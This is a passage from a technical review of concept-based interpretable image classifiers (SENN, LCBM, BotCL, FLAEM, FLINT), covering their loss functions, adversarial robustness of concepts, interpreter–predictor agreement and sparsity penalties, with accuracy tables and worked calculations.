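Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, exploited this gap. They trained a SENN with 12 concepts on MNIST, using the original code. For an image $x$ with label $y$, they picked a target image $x_t$ of a different digit and looked for a modified image $x^*$ that minimised

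$$\|h(x^*) - h(x_t)\| + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_y(f(x^*), y).$$

The first term pulls the concept activations towards those of the target, and the second keeps the original label. The search uses projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps and keeps every pixel within 0.3 of its original value. That limit is large if pixels run from 0 to 1, as they usually do for MNIST, but a person would still recognise the digit.

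In their main example, they modified an image of a 9 so that its concept activations were close to those of a 2, and SENN still classified it as a 9. Across the whole test set, they tried 100 random targets per image and kept the closest match that preserved the label. In concept activations, the modified images were typically closer to an image of another digit than an unmodified image is to its nearest neighbour of the same digit. The attack achieved this with only 100 candidates per image, whereas they found the nearest neighbours by searching every pair in the test set.

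The weights $\theta(x)$ hardly changed, which surprised Zheng and colleagues, who had expected them to change as they would for a 2. The modified 9 had roughly the concepts of a 2 but the weights of a 9, and the weighted sum still gave 9. With the weights of a real 2, similar concepts give 2. This suggests that much of the evidence for SENN's label is in the weights. In such cases the weights determine the label, and a large network computes them from the whole image with no explanation of how.

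Zheng and colleagues ran a similar attack on PrototypeDL, an earlier model with constant weights whose concepts are distances to 15 learned example digits. Constant weights give a perfect stability score for every input. Yet the attack moved one image of a 2 from being closest to a prototype of a 2, at a distance of 0.23, to being closest to a prototype of a 0, at 0.94, without changing its label. After the attack, images were about as far from the prototypes of their own digit as from those of the nearest wrong one. FLINT's weights are also fixed, so it would get the same perfect score whether or not its concepts were stable.

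SENN's explanations were accurate even under attack, because the concepts did change and the score was still their weighted sum. The fault lay in the model, not in the report of its computation. But Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had also promised that similar inputs would receive similar explanations, and their penalty covers only the weights, not the concepts. To stabilize the concepts, Zheng and colleagues proposed training on attacked images and directly limiting how fast $h(x)$ can change with $x$.

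### LCBM's embeddings

De Santis and colleagues argued that one number per concept carries too little information, especially when the designer wants only a few concepts. For a "vehicle" concept, for example, the vehicle's colour and size may matter too. LCBM therefore gives each concept both an on-off score and an embedding, a vector of 128 numbers.

A frozen, pretrained network first turns the picture into a list of features. For each concept $j$, a small network turns these features into the embedding $e_j$. The concept also has a prototype $t_j$, a learned vector of the same length that is the same for every picture. The closer the match between the two, the likelier the concept is to be active:

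$$\pi_j = \sigma(e_j \cdot t_j),$$

where the sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. The score $z_j$ is then a random draw that equals 1 with probability $\pi_j$ and 0 otherwise. During training, a smooth approximation of the draw allows gradients to pass through it.

The score of class $c$ is

$$s_c(x) = \sum_j w_c(e_j)\, z_j,$$

where $w_c$ is a small network that computes the concept's weight for that class from its embedding. An inactive concept contributes nothing, and an active one contributes exactly its weight. In one example, LCBM correctly classified a CIFAR-100 picture of a turtle. Its concepts for reptiles and for water and aquatic animals were active, and so, by mistake, was a concept for trucks, but the truck concept's weight for "turtle" was negative.

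SENN computes all its weights together from the picture, while LCBM computes each concept's weight only from that concept's embedding. The embedding comes from features of the whole picture, so the weight can still depend on all of it.

### Deriving the loss from a bound

FLINT's designers assembled their loss from separate penalties. De Santis and colleagues derived LCBM's from a probabilistic model in which hidden concepts $c$ generate both the picture $x$ and the label $y$. Ideally, training would maximise the probability of the observed pairs,

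$$\log p(x, y) = \log \int p(x \mid c)\, p(y \mid c)\, p(c)\, dc,$$

but nobody can compute this integral in practice. The standard solution, variational inference, introduces a network $q(c \mid x)$ that guesses the concepts from the picture. For any such $q$,

$$\log p(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(x,y,c) - \log q(c \mid x)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(c \mid x)\,\|\,p(c \mid x,y)\big).$$

The KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is never negative, so the expectation is a lower bound on $\log p(x,y)$. Because the model assumes that the picture and the label are independent once the concepts are known, the bound splits into three terms:

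$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x \mid c)] + \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(y \mid c)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(c \mid x)\,\|\,p(c)\big).$$

The first term rewards reconstructing the picture accurately, and the second rewards classifying it correctly. The third keeps the concepts close to a prior $p(c)$, which sets how often each one should be active. FLINT's loss has similar aims, except that LCBM predicts the labels itself and has no separate predictor to match.

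The prior applies only to the on-off scores. De Santis and colleagues treat each embedding as a fixed function of the image, so no term in the loss limits how much information the embedding carries. LCBM also has no counterpart to SENN's stability penalty.

### Accuracy on seven datasets

De Santis and colleagues compared LCBM with several models that learn concepts without concept labels, and with an ordinary network trained end to end. One baseline was BotCL, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*. BotCL learns where in the image each concept appears, reduces this to a single activation between 0 and 1, and applies one fixed weight matrix. One version learns its concepts by reconstructing the image, and the other uses a contrastive loss, which makes activations similar within a class and different between classes. Another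 baseline, ProtoPNet, compares parts of the image with learned examples of parts.

The table gives accuracy in per cent with ResNet18 as the underlying network and the contrastive version of BotCL.

| Dataset | Concepts | Black box | LCBM | ProtoPNet | SENN | BotCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, even or odd | 10 | 98.6 | 97.3 | 97.5 | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNIST, sum of two digits | 10 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 70.5 | 59.6 | 44.8 |
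| CIFAR-10 | 15 | 81.5 | 81.3 | 75.3 | 75.6 | 77.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 59.5 | 57.9 | 50.8 | 43.5 | 33.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 30 | 57.6 | 57.8 | 39.6 | 38.2 | 33.6 |
| Skin lesions | 14 | 82.2 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 76.8 | 81.7 |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 112 | 68.0 | 60.5 | 55.8 | 44.8 | 51.1 |

LCBM's advantage is largest when there are far fewer concepts than classes. De Santis and colleagues report that it performs at most 1–2% worse than the black box. This holds for six of the datasets, but on CUB-200 the gap is 7.4 points.

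The flexible weights cannot fully explain these results, since SENN also has them and still does worse than BotCL on four of the seven datasets. The embeddings seem to matter more. When De Santis and colleagues varied embedding length on two datasets, accuracy rose with length and then levelled off.

Fixed weights are enough for some tasks, such as summing digits. LCBM's ten concepts on this task turned out to be the ten digits. If each digit $a$ that is present adds a fixed weight of $-(s - 2a)^2$ to the score for the sum $s$, the total is highest at $s = a + b$ when digits $a$ and $b$ are both present, and at $s = 2a$ when the same digit appears twice. These weights solve the task perfectly once the concepts identify the digits correctly, so BotCL's low accuracy here must come largely from its failure to find the digits.

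A stronger underlying network also narrows the gap. With a vision transformer in place of ResNet18, LCBM's lead over SENN fell from 14.5 to 4.4 points on CIFAR-100 and from 19.6 to 5.6 on Tiny ImageNet. LCBM also came within 0.6 points of the black-box model on CUB-200.

The size of LCBM's lead clearly depends on how well the baselines are tuned. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on CUB-200, also with ResNet18, BotCL reached 74.0%, slightly above the black box at 73.1%, while ProtoPNet reached 72.5% and SENN 64.2%. In the later comparison, BotCL is 17 points below the black box. The two groups used different set-ups, including 50 concepts in one and 112 in the other, so neither result refutes the other.

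BotCL's strong result with fixed weights seems to depend partly on information that its activations are not supposed to carry. They are meant to indicate only whether a concept is present, and a penalty pushes them towards 0 or 1. When Wang and colleagues strengthened this penalty, accuracy fell. They explained that the activations had also been encoding other information, such as the area a concept covers. A single number can therefore carry unintended information too, though much less than 128 numbers can.

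### Reconstruction and human labels

LCBM reconstructed its inputs more accurately than SENN on six datasets and tied with it on CUB-200. On the even-or-odd task, the mean squared error was 0.32 for LCBM, 0.62 for SENN and 1.40 for the reconstruction version of BotCL. LCBM's lower error is unsurprising because its decoder receives the whole embedding of every active concept. With ten concepts, that can be up to 1,280 numbers, compared with ten for the other two models. The lower error is therefore evidence about the embeddings, but it is little evidence about the scores that a reader sees.

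The comparison with human labels is more informative because it uses the scores. De Santis and colleagues matched each learned concept with one human-labelled concept and computed the F1 score, which combines the share of a concept's activations that are correct with the share of true cases in which it activates. They also included LF-CBM, which gets its concepts from a vision-language model.

| Dataset | LCBM | SENN | BotCL (contrastive) | ProtoPNet | LF-CBM |
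|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, even or odd | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| MNIST, sum of two digits | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Skin lesions | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| CUB-200 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

The even-or-odd result is impressive because LCBM's concepts matched the ten digits even though its training labels gave only each digit's parity. But in four of these datasets the human "concepts" are categories of objects, such as digits, types of lesion or CIFAR-100's broad groups of classes. Only the bird labels describe parts and attributes, the kind of concept a person would cite as a reason, and LCBM scored lowest on these. In a user study by De Santis and colleagues, people found LCBM's concepts easier to recognise than BotCL's.

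*Concept Activation Regions* (2022) examines a SENN model trained on MNIST with five concepts. Three corresponded well to a vertical line, a horizontal line and a loop. The other two matched none of the labelled strokes well.

### What flexible weights cost the reader

Unlike FLINT, SENN and LCBM have no single table of weights for a reader to inspect. A reader can average a concept's contribution over many pictures, but the average may hide that the concept supports a class in some pictures and counts against it in others.

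A compromise is to allow only a few sets of weights. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (Barbiero, 2026) describes mixtures of linear models, which combine the predictions of a fixed number of linear models and weight them differently for each input. A reader could inspect every model's weights and then see which models mattered for a given picture.

The embeddings raise a harder problem, because two pictures can have the same score for a concept but very different embeddings. In an extreme case, one concept could be active in every picture while its embedding encoded the class. The weight networks would then recover the class from that embedding, and every explanation would contain only that concept. LCBM's reconstruction term and prior discourage this solution, but milder versions remain possible.

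This problem does occur in related models that have concept labels. *Concept Embedding Models* (2022), which introduced embeddings of this kind, found that embeddings with the same concept activation clustered by class. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) found that such models were more accurate when their embeddings encoded more about the class, regardless of the concepts.

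Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, treat both embeddings and input-dependent weights as side channels, routes by which information reaches the prediction without passing through the concepts. They measure reliance on a side channel by replacing its contents with values that don't depend on the input and counting how often the predicted class stays the same. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, even on a digit-addition task they could have solved from the labelled concepts alone.

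By contrast, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that extra information is often necessary, because real lists of concepts are rarely complete. On CUB-200, a model restricted to 22 labelled concepts reached 47.6% accuracy, while one with 500 additional unlabelled activations reached 73.3%. The second model still used the labelled concepts much as the restricted model did. On average, 4.3 of its five largest weights for a class were on the same concepts, about as many as two restricted models share when they start from different random weights. Without a special training term, the overlap fell to 2.0.

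That term trains the model to predict the class correctly when all the labelled concepts are set to their true values. LCBM has no true values to use, so Espinosa Zarlenga's defence doesn't automatically extend to it. Debot and Marra's remedy might, because it penalises the difference between the predictions with and without the side channel, which requires no concept labels. In one of their models, which judged whether a face looked young, the penalty moved the largest weights from unnamed activations to concepts such as grey hair, and accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%. But that model's concepts had labels, and LCBM, which has 30 concepts for 200 classes, may depend far more on its embeddings.

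## Making the concept output agree with the predictor

The interpreter's concepts cannot explain the predictor's output if the interpreter gives a different output. FLINT's loss therefore includes an output-fidelity term, which penalises differences between the outputs of the interpreter $g$ and the predictor $f$. The related systems do the same with other formulas, and the choice of formula affects both models.

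### The direction of the loss

Parekh and colleagues define FLINT's output-fidelity loss as a cross-entropy,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{of}} = -\sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} g(x)^\top \log f(x).$$

For one image, this is the average of $-\log f_c$ over the classes, weighted by the interpreter's probabilities $g_c$. The interpreter's output takes the place that the true label has in ordinary training, and the predictor's output takes the place of the model's output. The order matters because cross-entropy is not symmetric. The FLINT paper does not discuss the order, but its consequences follow from the formula.

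If $f$ is fixed, the loss is linear in $g$, so it is lowest when $g$ puts all its weight on the class with the smallest $-\log f_c$, which is the predictor's top class. For $f = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$, an interpreter that outputs the same probabilities has a loss of 0.80, while one that puts all its weight on the first class has a loss of 0.36. Putting all the weight on the first class would still minimize the loss if $f$ were $(0.4, 0.35, 0.25)$.

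*Listen to Interpret* (Parekh, Parekh and colleagues, 2022), a later paper by some of FLINT's designers, uses the reverse order, $-f(x)^\top \log g(x)$, to train an interpreter for a frozen audio classifier. With $f$ fixed, this loss is lowest when $g$ matches $f$'s probabilities exactly. The table compares the two losses for $f = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$.

| Interpreter's output | FLINT's loss | Reverse loss |
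|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), a copy of $f$ | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.39 | 1.40 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.36 | infinite |
| (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) | 1.60 | 3.69 |

In the last row, the interpreter assigns almost all its probability to the wrong class. Both losses penalise this, but FLINT's corrects it far more slowly. Under the reverse loss, the gradient for the first class's score is $g_1 - f_1 = -0.69$. Under FLINT's loss, it is only about $-0.012$, because it includes a factor of $g_1$, which is 0.01 here.

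FLINT's order suits its designers' measure of success, which is how often the two models choose the same class. It is less suitable for showing how strongly the concepts favoured one class over another. In the example, the predictor assigns the first class 3.5 times the probability of the second, but the loss keeps falling as the interpreter's ratio grows beyond that. The concept contributions would then favour the first class more strongly than the predictor does. The other penalties and the interpreter's small size limit this exaggeration, but nobody seems to have measured how much of it remains.

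### The pull on the predictor

When $g$ is fixed and $f$ can change, FLINT's loss is an ordinary cross-entropy with $g$ as the target, and it is lowest at $f = g$. In joint training, the predictor therefore also moves towards its interpreter.

Adding the classification loss shows how strong this pull is. Let $y$ be the true label, written as a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and let $\beta$ be the weight of the fidelity term. For a single image and a fixed $g$, the sum of the two losses is lowest at

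$$f = \frac{y + \beta g}{1 + \beta}.$$

The predictor in effect learns from a weighted average of the label and the interpreter's output. The interpreter's output makes up a third of this target on MNIST, where $\beta$ is 0.5, about 9% on QuickDraw, where $\beta$ is 0.1, and half on CUB-200, where $\beta$ is 1. If the interpreter assigned all its probability to the wrong bird on CUB-200, the target would be split equally between that bird and the right one. This calculation leaves out the hidden layers that the two models share, through which a change to $f$ also changes $g$. Parekh and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy in the predictor, so including the interpreter's output in the target seems to do little harm in practice.

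When both models are being trained, the fidelity loss reaches zero only if both assign probability 1 to the same class, so it rewards confidence as well as agreement. The reverse loss, which swaps the two models' roles, does too. For a fixed $g$ it is linear in $f$, so it pushes the predictor towards assigning probability 1 to the interpreter's top class. This matters for *Tackling Interpretability in Audio Classification Networks with Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Parekh, Parekh and colleagues, 2023), which kept the reverse order when training the classifier and the interpreter jointly.

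Parekh and colleagues found that a large $\beta$ also made FLINT's concepts merely duplicate the classes, as happened when the interpreter took its input from ResNet18's last block. They looked for a value high enough to bring agreement to around 90% without causing this problem. They needed a lower value for QuickDraw than for MNIST.

### How often the two models agree

The table gives the percentage of test images on which FLINT's interpreter and predictor predicted the same class. It also includes LIME and VIBI. VIBI selects a few pieces of the image and uses them to approximate the predictor's answer.

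| Dataset | Classes | FLINT | VIBI | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 98.7 | 96.6 | 95.6 |
| FashionMNIST | 10 | 91.5 | 88.4 | 67.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 93.2 | 65.5 | 31.5 |
| QuickDraw | 10 | 90.8 | 78.6 | 76.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 85.2 | – | – |
| CUB-200 | 200 | 80.0 | – | – |

The first four rows are averages over four training runs, and the last two come from single runs.

Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with LIME and VIBI is unfair. Those methods treat the predictor as a black box, while FLINT's interpreter takes its input from hidden layers, where most of the predictor's computation is already done. The baselines also used little of the image. On CIFAR-10, VIBI selected 20 of the 64 four-by-four blocks of pixels, and LIME selected 40 of the 256 two-by-two blocks, settings that had given the best agreement in VIBI's original experiments on other data.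 FLINT's predictor was also trained to agree with FLINT's interpreter, but not with LIME or VIBI. This training seems to matter less, since FLINT still reached 89.1% agreement on CIFAR-10 with a frozen predictor. The large gap on CIFAR-10 is therefore mainly evidence that access to late hidden layers makes a predictor easier to imitate.

Some of the agreement also follows from accuracy alone. On MNIST the predictor is right on 98.9% of the images and the interpreter on 98.3%, so they must both be right, and therefore agree, on at least 97.2%. The observed agreement of 98.7% is barely higher. On CIFAR-10 the same calculation gives a minimum of 68.5%, so the observed 93.2% is much better evidence that the interpreter follows this particular predictor.

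The interpreter and the predictor disagree more often when there are many classes, but the disagreements are often mild. The class the predictor ranked first was among the interpreter's top five for 97.3% of the CIFAR-100 images and 96.7% of the bird images.

### What a disagreement means

Parekh and colleagues studied disagreements on QuickDraw, which had the lowest agreement of their four main datasets. The class the predictor chose was among the interpreter's top two for 94.7% of the drawings and among its top three for 96.9%. They worried most about the 141 test drawings (0.7%) for which the predictor was right but its class was not in the interpreter's top three.

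The interpreter misclassified only three of the apple drawings that the predictor classified correctly, and none of the three looks like an apple. To check this impression, Parekh and colleagues computed each drawing's projection depth, a measure of how central a point is within a dataset. Each drawing is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. Along any direction in this space, the drawing lies some distance from the median of the 8,000 training apples, measured relative to their typical spread. If $d$ is the largest such distance over all directions, the depth is $1/(1+d)$, so outliers have a low depth. The three drawings had low depths compared with 100 other apples.

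Parekh and colleagues suggest that disagreement is a reason to doubt a prediction. Three apples are weak evidence for this, especially as the predictor got all three right, but the published accuracies provide a better test. On QuickDraw, the predictor is right on 85.7% of the drawings and the interpreter on 85.4%, and they disagree on 9.2%. When they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the predictor's lead of 0.3 points comes entirely from the disagreements. At most one of them can be right when they disagree, so the predictor is right on at most 52% of the disagreements and at least 89% of the agreements.

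Disagreement is therefore a warning sign on this dataset. The same calculation for FashionMNIST gives a weaker contrast, at most 72% versus at least 92%. A low probability for the predictor's top class might flag many of the same images without an interpreter, but the FLINT experiments don't compare the two signals.

For datasets with many classes, Parekh and colleagues suggest that the concepts can still be useful when the interpreter and predictor choose different classes, if the predictor's class is near the top of the interpreter's list. I think this is risky. In the earlier three-concept example, the interpreter scores class A at 2.6 and class B at 0.9. Suppose the predictor chooses B. Concepts 1 and 2 contribute 0.4 and 0.5 to B's score, so their relevances for B are 0.8 and 1, and an explanation of B would list both as strong reasons. But concept 1 adds 2.6 more to A's score than to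 B's, and is the main reason the interpreter ranks B below A. Comparing the two classes in the explanation would at least make this conflict visible.

Agreement on the class doesn't fully solve the problem, because the explanation still describes the interpreter's calculation rather than the predictor's. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, define a fidelity error for post-hoc methods that rebuild a hidden layer from concepts and pass the result through the rest of the original network. The error is the root mean square distance between the original outputs and the outputs computed from the concepts. This is stricter than counting matching classes. For example, outputs of (0.51, 0.49) and (0.99, 0.01) give the same class but are far apart.

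Kůr and colleagues prove that the sum of the concept contributions differs from the original output by at most the fidelity error plus an additivity error, which measures how far the contributions are from adding up to the concept-based output. FLINT's class scores are exact sums of concept contributions, so their additivity error is zero and the whole gap is fidelity error. Kůr and colleagues can also limit the fidelity error, because a good reconstruction of the hidden layer guarantees similar outputs if the rest of the network isn't too sensitive to small changes. This guarantee doesn't apply to FLINT, because its decoder rebuilds the image instead of the hidden layer and its interpreter has its own output layer. FLINT's agreement with the predictor therefore has to be checked by experiment. Measuring agreement can't show whether the predictor depends on the same concepts as the interpreter.

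### FLAEM

*A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* (Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues, 2021) introduced a system that later papers call FLAEM. Its layout is much like FLINT's, usually with ResNet18 as the predictor, but its interpreter is simpler. The concept encoder, which reads the predictor's last features, and the second classifier, which reads the concepts, are each a single fully connected layer. The basic loss adds a reconstruction term and a fidelity term to the classification error, but has no penalty for using many concepts at once.

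Sarkar and colleagues do not give a formula for the fidelity term. Garg, Vemuri and Balasubramanian (2024), from the same institute, describe it in *Advancing Ante Hoc Explainable Models through Generative Adversarial Networks* as the mean squared error between the two classifiers' outputs. This loss is symmetric, and its minimum is an exact match whichever model is fixed. For $f = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$, an interpreter that copies $f$ has a loss of 0, while one that assigns probability 1 to the first class has a loss of 0.14 (summing the squares over the classes), so exaggerating the predictor's confidence does not reduce the loss.

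If the dataset has concept labels, designers can add a further term that penalises activations that differ from those labels. If not, they can add a term that trains the concepts on a task that needs no human labels. In this task, the system rotates each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and has to recover the angle from the concept activations alone.

| Dataset | Classes | Concepts | Predictor accuracy (%) | Accuracy from concepts (%) | Agreement (%) |
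|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10 | 91.68 | 90.86 | 99.11 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 100 | 65.09 | 59.73 | 90.22 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 50 | 85 | 81.04 | 79.29 | 97.84 |
| AwA2 with concept labels | 50 | 85 | 85.70 | 83.30 | 97.19 |
| CUB-200 | 200 | 312 | 63.05 | 61.49 | 97.52 |
| CUB-200 with concept labels | 200 | 312 | 65.28 | 62.59 | 95.87 |

Agreement is highest where there are at least as many concepts as classes, and the architecture may explain this. ResNet18 normally ends in a single linear layer. If FLAEM's does too, and its concept encoder is purely linear, ten concepts can copy the ten class scores, and the second classifier can pass them on unchanged. Agreement would then be perfect, but the concepts would not explain the prediction. FLAEM seems to have come close to this on CIFAR-10, where Sarkar and colleagues observed that each concept matched a single class. With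 15 concepts, it learned two each for horses, trucks and cars instead of dividing these classes into parts. They attributed this to CIFAR-10's classes sharing few high-level features. But FLINT, on the same dataset, found a concept for the wheels and upper bodywork that cars and trucks share, so FLAEM's design must be at least partly responsible.

ImageNet is a harder test because 100 concepts must represent 1,000 classes. Agreement fell to 90.22%, but classes did share concepts, including one that responded to tigers, cheetahs and several kinds of cat.

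Concept labels made both classifiers more accurate but slightly reduced their agreement. On AwA2 and CUB-200, the rotation task raised accuracy from concepts by 0.3 to 0.5 points and lowered the predictor's accuracy by about 1.1 points. Sarkar and colleagues call accuracy from concepts "faithfulness", but it measures how well the concepts predict the true label, and the predictor may have reached that label by other means.

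Later tests were less favourable to FLAEM. When Garg and colleagues reran it on CIFAR-100, the predictor reached 64.46% accuracy but the concepts only 44.65%, so the two classifiers can have agreed on at most about 80% of the images. Garg and colleagues' own variant replaces the decoder with an image generator and trains a second network to tell its images from real ones, but accuracy from concepts never rose above 46.2%. In Parekh and colleagues' VisCoIN experiments, FLAEM's concepts gave 51.8% accuracy on CUB-200 and 50.0% on a dataset of 196 car models, compared with 77.2% and 76.0% for FLINT. FLAEM was slightly ahead on a task with two classes. FLINT's designers ran this comparison, so one might discount it somewhat, but Garg and colleagues had no stake in FLINT and also found weak concepts on a task with many classes.

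### A decision tree as the interpreter

*A Joint Learning Framework for Bridging Defect Prediction and Interpretation* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies joint training to predicting which pieces of code contain bugs. The inputs are measurements of the code, such as its length, its complexity and how much it depends on other code. The predictor is a small convolutional network. The interpreter is a soft decision tree, four levels deep, that takes the same measurements as input and has no concept layer. Each branching point converts a weighted sum of the measurements into a probability of taking the right-hand branch, and each leaf holds probabilities for "buggy" and "clean".

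The method builds on knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". The teacher is normally fixed, but here both models train together, so the tree also influences the network. The loss has four terms: each model's squared error on the true labels, a cross-entropy between their outputs, and a squared difference between their scores before the softmax. As in FLINT, the interpreter's probabilities are the weights in the cross-entropy.

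However, this cross-entropy term can have had very little effect. Xu and colleagues divide all the scores by a "temperature" of 100 before the softmax, which makes the probabilities almost equal. If each model's two scores differ by 5, its probabilities become about 0.51 and 0.49. The term then differs by only 0.00125 between complete agreement on the class and complete disagreement, while a confident mistake about a label can add about 1 to the loss. Distillation methods often compensate by multiplying the term by the square of the temperature, but the published formula does not. If the code follows the formula, the agreement must come mostly from matching the scores directly and from the labels that both models learn.

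Across 20 datasets, the tree agreed with the network on 85.7% of the test cases on average, compared with 71.7% for LIME. The tree did better on 18 datasets, tied on one and did worse on log4j (57.1% against 78.6%). The log4j percentages are consistent with a test set of only 14 cases, which would make LIME's lead three cases.

The averages are hard to interpret because bugs are rare in most of the datasets. In PC2, only 0.41% of the code is defective, so two models that almost always predict "clean" will agree nearly every time, however they reach their predictions. The tree's average accuracy against the true labels was 80.2%. If the test sets have the same class proportions as the full datasets, always predicting the more common class would have averaged about 82%.

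Xu and colleagues also report that the tree gave the same explanation in all ten runs, while LIME's explanations overlapped by an average of 65% between runs. This consistency is useful to a developer, but any method without random sampling would have it, even if its explanations were poor.

Their most surprising result is that joint training improved the predictor. Its average F-measure, which balances missed bugs against false alarms, rose from 0.672 to 0.771. But the jointly trained network has exactly the same F-measure, 0.8621, and the same value of a second measure on four datasets that range from 549 to 9,466 cases. This is almost certainly an error in the table. Without those four datasets, the average still rises substantially, from 0.680 to 0.748. On nine datasets, LIME's agreement with the predictor equals its accuracy on the true labels to four decimal places. These should rarely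 coincide unless the predictor makes no mistakes, so LIME's average of 71.7% may be wrong too.

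## Keeping few concepts active

An interpreter can agree with the predictor on every image and still be unreadable if all of its concepts contribute to every prediction. FLINT's loss therefore includes three terms that control which concepts are active and how strongly. Let $\bar\Phi$ be the average of the activations $\Phi(x)$ over a batch, the group of inputs that training processes in one step. Parekh and colleagues define the conciseness and diversity loss as

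$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cd}} = \sum_x \mathcal{E}(\Phi(x)) + \eta \sum_x \|\Phi(x)\|_1 - \mathcal{E}(\bar\Phi).$$

The first term penalises high entropy in the activations for a single input, the second penalises their total size, and the third rewards high entropy in the batch average.

### What low entropy rewards

The entropy of a list of activations $v$ is $\mathcal{E}(v) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where the softmax function turns the activations into shares $p_i$ that add up to 1. Entropy is highest when all the shares are equal and approaches zero as one share approaches 1. The table gives the entropy for a layer of 25 concepts, the number in FLINT's MNIST model. It also gives the $\ell_1$ norm, which for non-negative activations is their sum.

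| Activations of the 25 concepts | Entropy | $\ell_1$ norm |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0 | 3.22 | 0 |
| One at 3, the rest at 0 | 2.42 | 3 |
| One at 8, the rest at 0 | 0.07 | 8 |
| Two at 8, the rest at 0 | 0.73 | 16 |
| One at 13, the rest at 5 | 0.07 | 133 |

A layer with no active concepts has the highest possible entropy, $\log 25 \approx 3.22$, because softmax turns 25 zeros into 25 equal shares. Activating one concept at 3 lowers the entropy only moderately, because that concept contributes $e^3 \approx 20$ to the softmax sum while the 24 inactive ones contribute $e^0 = 1$ each, for a total of 24. At an activation of 8, the active concept contributes about 2,981 and the entropy is close to zero.

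Every concept is active in the last row, yet the entropy is the same as when one concept is active and the other 24 are zero. Softmax depends only on the differences between activations, so adding 5 to all of them does not change the entropy. Low entropy therefore means one activation is much larger than the rest, whether or not the rest are zero.

Entropy also keeps falling as the largest activation grows, so this term doesn't limit how large that activation can get. Parekh and colleagues found that this often made training go badly, so they added the $\ell_1$ penalty. That penalty clearly separates the last row of the table from the third.

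The $\ell_1$ penalty can fall without making the explanation any shorter. Halving every activation and doubling the output weights $W$ halves the penalty but leaves the class scores and relevances unchanged. Entropy counteracts this because it rises when shrinking the activations makes their shares more equal. Halving the single activation of 8 raises the entropy from 0.07 to 1.59.

The balance between the entropy and $\ell_1$ penalties depends on $\eta$. Increasing activation $i$ lowers the entropy at a rate of $p_i(\log p_i + \mathcal{E})$, which never exceeds about 0.86 for the 24 concepts of the QuickDraw model. The $\ell_1$ penalty rises at a rate of $\eta$, which is 3 on QuickDraw. By the published formula, the two penalties together would therefore push every activation to zero, so the fidelity and reconstruction terms must keep the concepts active. Entropy still affects which concepts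 stay active. In a 25-concept layer with one concept at 5, another at 3 and the rest at zero, it subtracts 0.63 from the $\ell_1$ rate on the stronger concept and adds 0.12 to the rate on the weaker one.

Computing the shares differently makes the entropy sensitive to zeros. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) look for concepts in networks that are already trained. They divide each activation by the sum of all the activations instead of applying softmax. A single active concept then has zero entropy whatever its size, while the last row of the table has an entropy of 3.19, close to the maximum. This entropy does not constrain the overall size of the activations.

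Outside this literature, *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) tested common measures against six criteria and found that only the Gini index met them all. The Gini index, best known as a measure of income inequality, does not change when all the activations double, and it falls when the same amount is added to each. FLINT's entropy can change when the activations double, but it stays the same when the same amount is added to each. The Gini index is 0.96 when one concept is active, whether its activation is 3 or 8, and 0.06 for the last row.

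### Using many concepts across a batch

If every image activated the same concept at 8 and left the rest at zero, the entropy for each input would be very low, but the concept would not help distinguish between classes. The diversity term prevents this by rewarding high entropy in the batch average, which in this case would be only 0.07 out of a possible 3.22.

Parekh and colleagues took the entropy terms from *SUBIC* (Jain, Zepeda and colleagues, 2017), an image search system that stores each image as a very short code for fast comparison. The code consists of $M$ blocks of $K$ positions, with exactly one position active in each block. Penalizing entropy within a block pushes it towards a single active position, and rewarding entropy across a batch spreads the use of the positions evenly.

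FLINT in effect uses a single block. The ideal code for its first term has one dominant concept per image, so 25 concepts allow only 25 such codes. Five blocks of five concepts, with one active per block, would allow $5^5 = 3{,}125$. This seems better suited to explanations that combine several concepts, but Parekh and colleagues do not report trying it.

FLINT also changed the order of operations in the diversity term. Jain and colleagues apply softmax to each image's activations and then average the resulting shares, whereas FLINT averages the activations before applying softmax. As a result, the term penalizes unused concepts much less. Suppose a batch contains ten classes in equal numbers and each class activates its own concept at 8, leaving 15 of the 25 concepts unused. The ten active concepts then average only 0.8, which is close enough to zero that softmax spreads the shares fairly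 evenly across all 25. FLINT's diversity score is 3.14 out of a possible 3.22, while the original version gives 2.34.

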